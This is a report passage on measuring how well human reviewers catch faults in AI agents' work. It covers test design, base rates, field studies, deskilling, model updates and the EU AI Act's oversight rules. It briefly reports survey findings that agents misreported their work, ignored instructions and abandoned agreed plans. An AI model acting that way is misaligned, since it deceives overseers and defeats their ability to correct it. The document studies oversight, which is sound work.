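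Planted and natural faults of the same kind may also differ in how hard they are to find. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared how readily automatic tests detected different faults in software. Faults made by small mechanical changes to the code behaved much like real ones, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Evaluators therefore can't assume that planted faults are easier to find because somebody had to think of them. But people may struggle with different faults than automatic tests do, so the study doesn't show whether a review test with planted faults is too hard or too easy.

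An evaluator can check whether reviewers catch planted and natural faults at the same rate by including both kinds in the same test. Detecting a difference between hit rates of 80 and 60 percent takes about 80 trials with each kind, and more if a few people or a few faults supply most of the trials. The natural faults should come from a random sample of the agent's unreviewed work. Faults that caused trouble after a review are easier to collect, but reviewers have already missed them once, so they are probably harder to spot than average.

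Agents also fail in ways that a test with wrong lines of code doesn't cover. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had not done a job the way its user expected. In 15 percent of the 6,623 cases it found, the agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored instructions in 13 percent, departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, in 12 percent, and misreported what they had done in 10 percent. The researchers left out failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem, so these figures don't show how common these behaviours are compared with ordinary bugs.

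Asking staff is not a reliable way to choose which faults to plant. The same researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Across all 23 types of failure, the researchers detected no relationship between how often people recalled a type and how often they recognised it from a description.

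The users also tended to rate the most serious types of failure as the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, because nobody measured whether the users noticed the failures. If the users are right, an average hit rate overstates how well review protects against the worst failures. Subtle bugs that pass review were also a leading concern for 13 of the 21 experienced coding-agent users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026).

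### How carefully people check at work

People adjust their checking to what is at stake. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said that they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Among the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, one read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

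The same person using the same tool may therefore have a much lower hit rate for a demonstration than for a payment system. If a test doesn't state the consequences of a missed fault, operators have to guess how careful to be. Describing the consequences helps, but participants still don't lose real customers when they miss a fault. But they also know they are being watched, and they have nothing to do except the review. At work, one of the 12 interviewees watched YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background. Longer sessions and rarer faults are further reasons to expect a lower hit rate at work than in a short test.

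Recruitment can widen the gap between test results and oversight at work. An evaluator who tests code review in Python will usually choose people who know Python, but agents let people work in areas they don't know. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Others said they had to trust the agent when it used an unfamiliar software library. If such work is common in an organisation, some of the operators in the test should be equally unfamiliar with the material.

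### What field studies add

Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise much of the experimental research on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. They argue that researchers know too little about how people oversee AI in real settings. Several field studies from 2026 support the first criticism by describing work that a typical review test leaves out.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agent. The researchers found that developers moved back and forth between seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, instructing the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable material. A test in which everyone gets the same finished code covers only the reviewing stage.

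Getting the evidence for a check can also take much of the effort. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who used Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic, to analyse their own images of tissue. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, but the agent produced only static ones. Four people opened a separate image viewer, and one of them needed 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a usable view because the agent's script kept failing. An experiment that supplies all the evidence on one screen would not measure this delay, which could lead a busy scientist to skip the check.

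Many people check AI-generated code informally. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who had used AI for programming in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. In 53 percent of the accounts, the researcher reported running the code, but only 3 percent mentioned automated tests and 2 percent mentioned review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably linked to the kind of check they reported. The accounts come from a 2025 survey and cover AI coding tools in general, not just agents, and people may have checked more or less than they remembered.

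These studies can't show how many faults people catch, because the researchers didn't know which results were wrong. Hugie and colleagues state that they did not check whether the scientists' analyses were correct. No answer key existed for one step, finding the boundaries of cells. The researchers did record one apparent miss, in which a scientist decided that some unusually large cells were normal for the tissue when the agent had used an unsuitable method. But one case isn't enough to calculate the share of faults that people catch.

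The best defence of controlled tasks is that an experimenter who knows the answer can measure hits and false alarms, and can change the tool while keeping everything else the same. Field studies can show which faults occur, how long people have and which checks they usually make, so evaluators should use them to design the tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues have a stronger case against proxy measures, since even an artificial task can measure detection directly.

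An organisation can partly bridge the gap by auditing its real reviews. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 jobs and send back 300, of which experts confirm that 240 were faulty. The experts then examine a random 500 of the 9,700 approved jobs and find five faults. If the same share of all approved jobs is faulty, reviewers missed about 97 faults, and their hit rate was

240 ÷ (240 + 97) = 71 percent.

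The uncertainty is large because five faults is a very small sample. Even if the experts make no mistakes, the 95 percent interval for the hit rate runs from about 52 to 88 percent. Such an audit can show that the 80 percent from a test is far too optimistic, but confirming the figure closely would take thousands of expert checks.

### When the AI changes

A hit rate measured with one version of an AI system may not hold for the next. Suppose that 10 percent of an agent's jobs are faulty and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, so 2 percent of all jobs are faulty and go undetected. The agent's successor gets only 3 percent of jobs wrong, but its faulty work looks more plausible and reviewers catch only half of it. Undetected faults fall to 1.5 percent of all jobs, so the company is safer even though its reviewers do worse. If reviewers flag 20 percent of sound jobs in both cases, the share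 of flags that are correct falls from 31 to 7 percent, which makes the work more discouraging and may lead them to flag less often.

The kinds of failure that people report change quickly. *Babysitting AI Agents* reports that ignored instructions, abandoned plans and related failures fell from 31 percent of reported failures in January 2025 to 21 percent in June 2026. Over the same period, the share of reports about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time grew. The paper suggests that better models follow instructions more closely and so receive longer jobs. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show whether any kind of failure became rarer in absolute terms. Still, a set of test faults collected in early 2025 would have poorly matched the complaints of mid-2026.

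Research on people's habits may become outdated just as quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let an agent do, warns that some of the behaviour it describes may change as the tools change.

An organisation should repeat its test when it changes:

- the AI system that people oversee;
- the AI assistant inside the oversight tool;
- the jobs or permissions that it gives the agent;
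- the automatic checks that reviewers can see, because a new check can turn a silent defect into a visible one.

A change of model is easy to overlook. Minor service disruptions forced Hugie and colleagues to switch versions of Claude during their study, so six scientists worked with one version, three with another and one with both. The researchers recorded which version each scientist used and drew no conclusions about the differences.

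A full test after every update would be too expensive, but a smaller one can detect a large drop. Suppose reviewers used to catch 80 percent of faults. The evaluator gives them 50 faulty jobs from the new agent, mixed with sound ones, and runs a full test if they catch 34 or fewer of the faults. If reviewers still catch 80 percent, this happens only about 3 percent of the time. The small test detects a fall to 60 percent about 90 percent of the time, but a fall to 70 percent only about 43 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the 50 trials are independent, so the evaluator should spread the trials over many reviewers and many different faults.

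The faults should come from the new agent. Reusing the old faults would show whether the reviewers have changed, but not whether the new agent's mistakes are harder to spot.

### What happens to operators' skill

People may also get worse at finding faults because they work with AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, doctors at four Polish centres began regularly using AI software that detects polyps (growths in the bowel). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before the software was introduced and the rest from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

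HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop. That is about as wide as the interval would be if all 1,443 examinations were independent. But each doctor presumably performed many of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The study's design leaves open other explanations for the fall in detection. Nobody knew how many patients had an adenoma, so fewer of the later patients may have had one. Age and sex don't seem to explain the fall, because the link with AI remained when the researchers included both in their analysis, but the patients could have differed in other ways. A busier schedule after AI was introduced could also have lowered detection. The study had no comparison group of centres that continued without AI. According to a press release on Scimex, a science news site, the researchers stressed the limits of an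 observational study and called for more research.

Other specialists are less worried. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, and calls its result a reassuring signal. Doctors might learn from software that repeatedly points out growths they would have missed. The software could both teach doctors and weaken their skills, and which effect is stronger may depend on how they use it.

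Even if AI caused the Polish decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, in which case some practice without it might restore their performance. Either way, the finding concerns people who search for growths with AI help, not people who check an AI agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight requires. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues thought their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. This is plausible, but people are poor judges of their own performance, so an organisation should measure it.

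A company could give a review assistant to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers now and to the rest in six months. It would test everyone without the assistant at the start and again just before the second group gets it. If the first group's hit rate fell from 70 to 62 percent and the second group's from 70 to 69, the assistant would have reduced unaided performance by about 7 points. The company should also test the first group with the assistant. A loss of unaided skill might do little harm while the assistant catches most faults, but it would matter a great deal for the faults the assistant misses.

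### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants. A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk just because it edits billing software.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

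- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

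These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

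Article 14 does not specify how a provider should show that oversight is effective. It sets no minimum hit rate, time limit or number of test operators. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. A provider could choose the hit rate of typical operators as one of these measures, but Article 9 doesn't require this. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Once the EU has formally adopted such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

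Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but give little indication of whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise argue that such rules are based on an unexamined assumption that oversight is feasible in practice. The FDA's guidance on software for reading medical images is far more specific. A provider that wants evidence for Article 14 could use much the same study design, with faulty and sound cases in place of patients with and without a disease.

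### What a test report should state

Readers can apply a result to their own organisation only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. The table shows the main details for an invented test of a code-review tool.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Operators | 24 of the company's 60 billing reviewers, chosen at random; two others declined |
| Training | 30 minutes with each tool, by which time reviewers had stopped getting faster |
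| Faults | 20 seeded and 20 natural silent defects, with separate results for each |
| Time | Limit of 15 minutes per job, as at work; the median review took nine |
| Base rate | 20 percent in the test and about 2 percent at work; reviewers knew neither figure |
| Versions | Name, version and date for the review tool, its AI assistant and the coding agent |
| Comparisons | The same reviewers with the old tool, and the AI assistant alone |
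| Hit rate | 80 percent (95 percent interval 68 to 89) |
| False-alarm rate | 12 percent (95 percent interval 8 to 17) |

The intervals should allow for differences between reviewers and between jobs. The report should also give the difference in hit rate between the two tools, with its own interval, because a hit rate of 80 percent with the new tool is no reason to switch if reviewers catch 78 percent with the old one.

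Another company can use these details to work out some of what to expect from its own reviewers. If 2 percent of its jobs are faulty and its reviewers match these hit and false-alarm rates, only about 12 percent of the jobs they flag will be faulty. If its reviewers have five minutes per job instead of 15, or oversee a different agent, the company can't calculate the new hit rate from the table and will have to run its own test.
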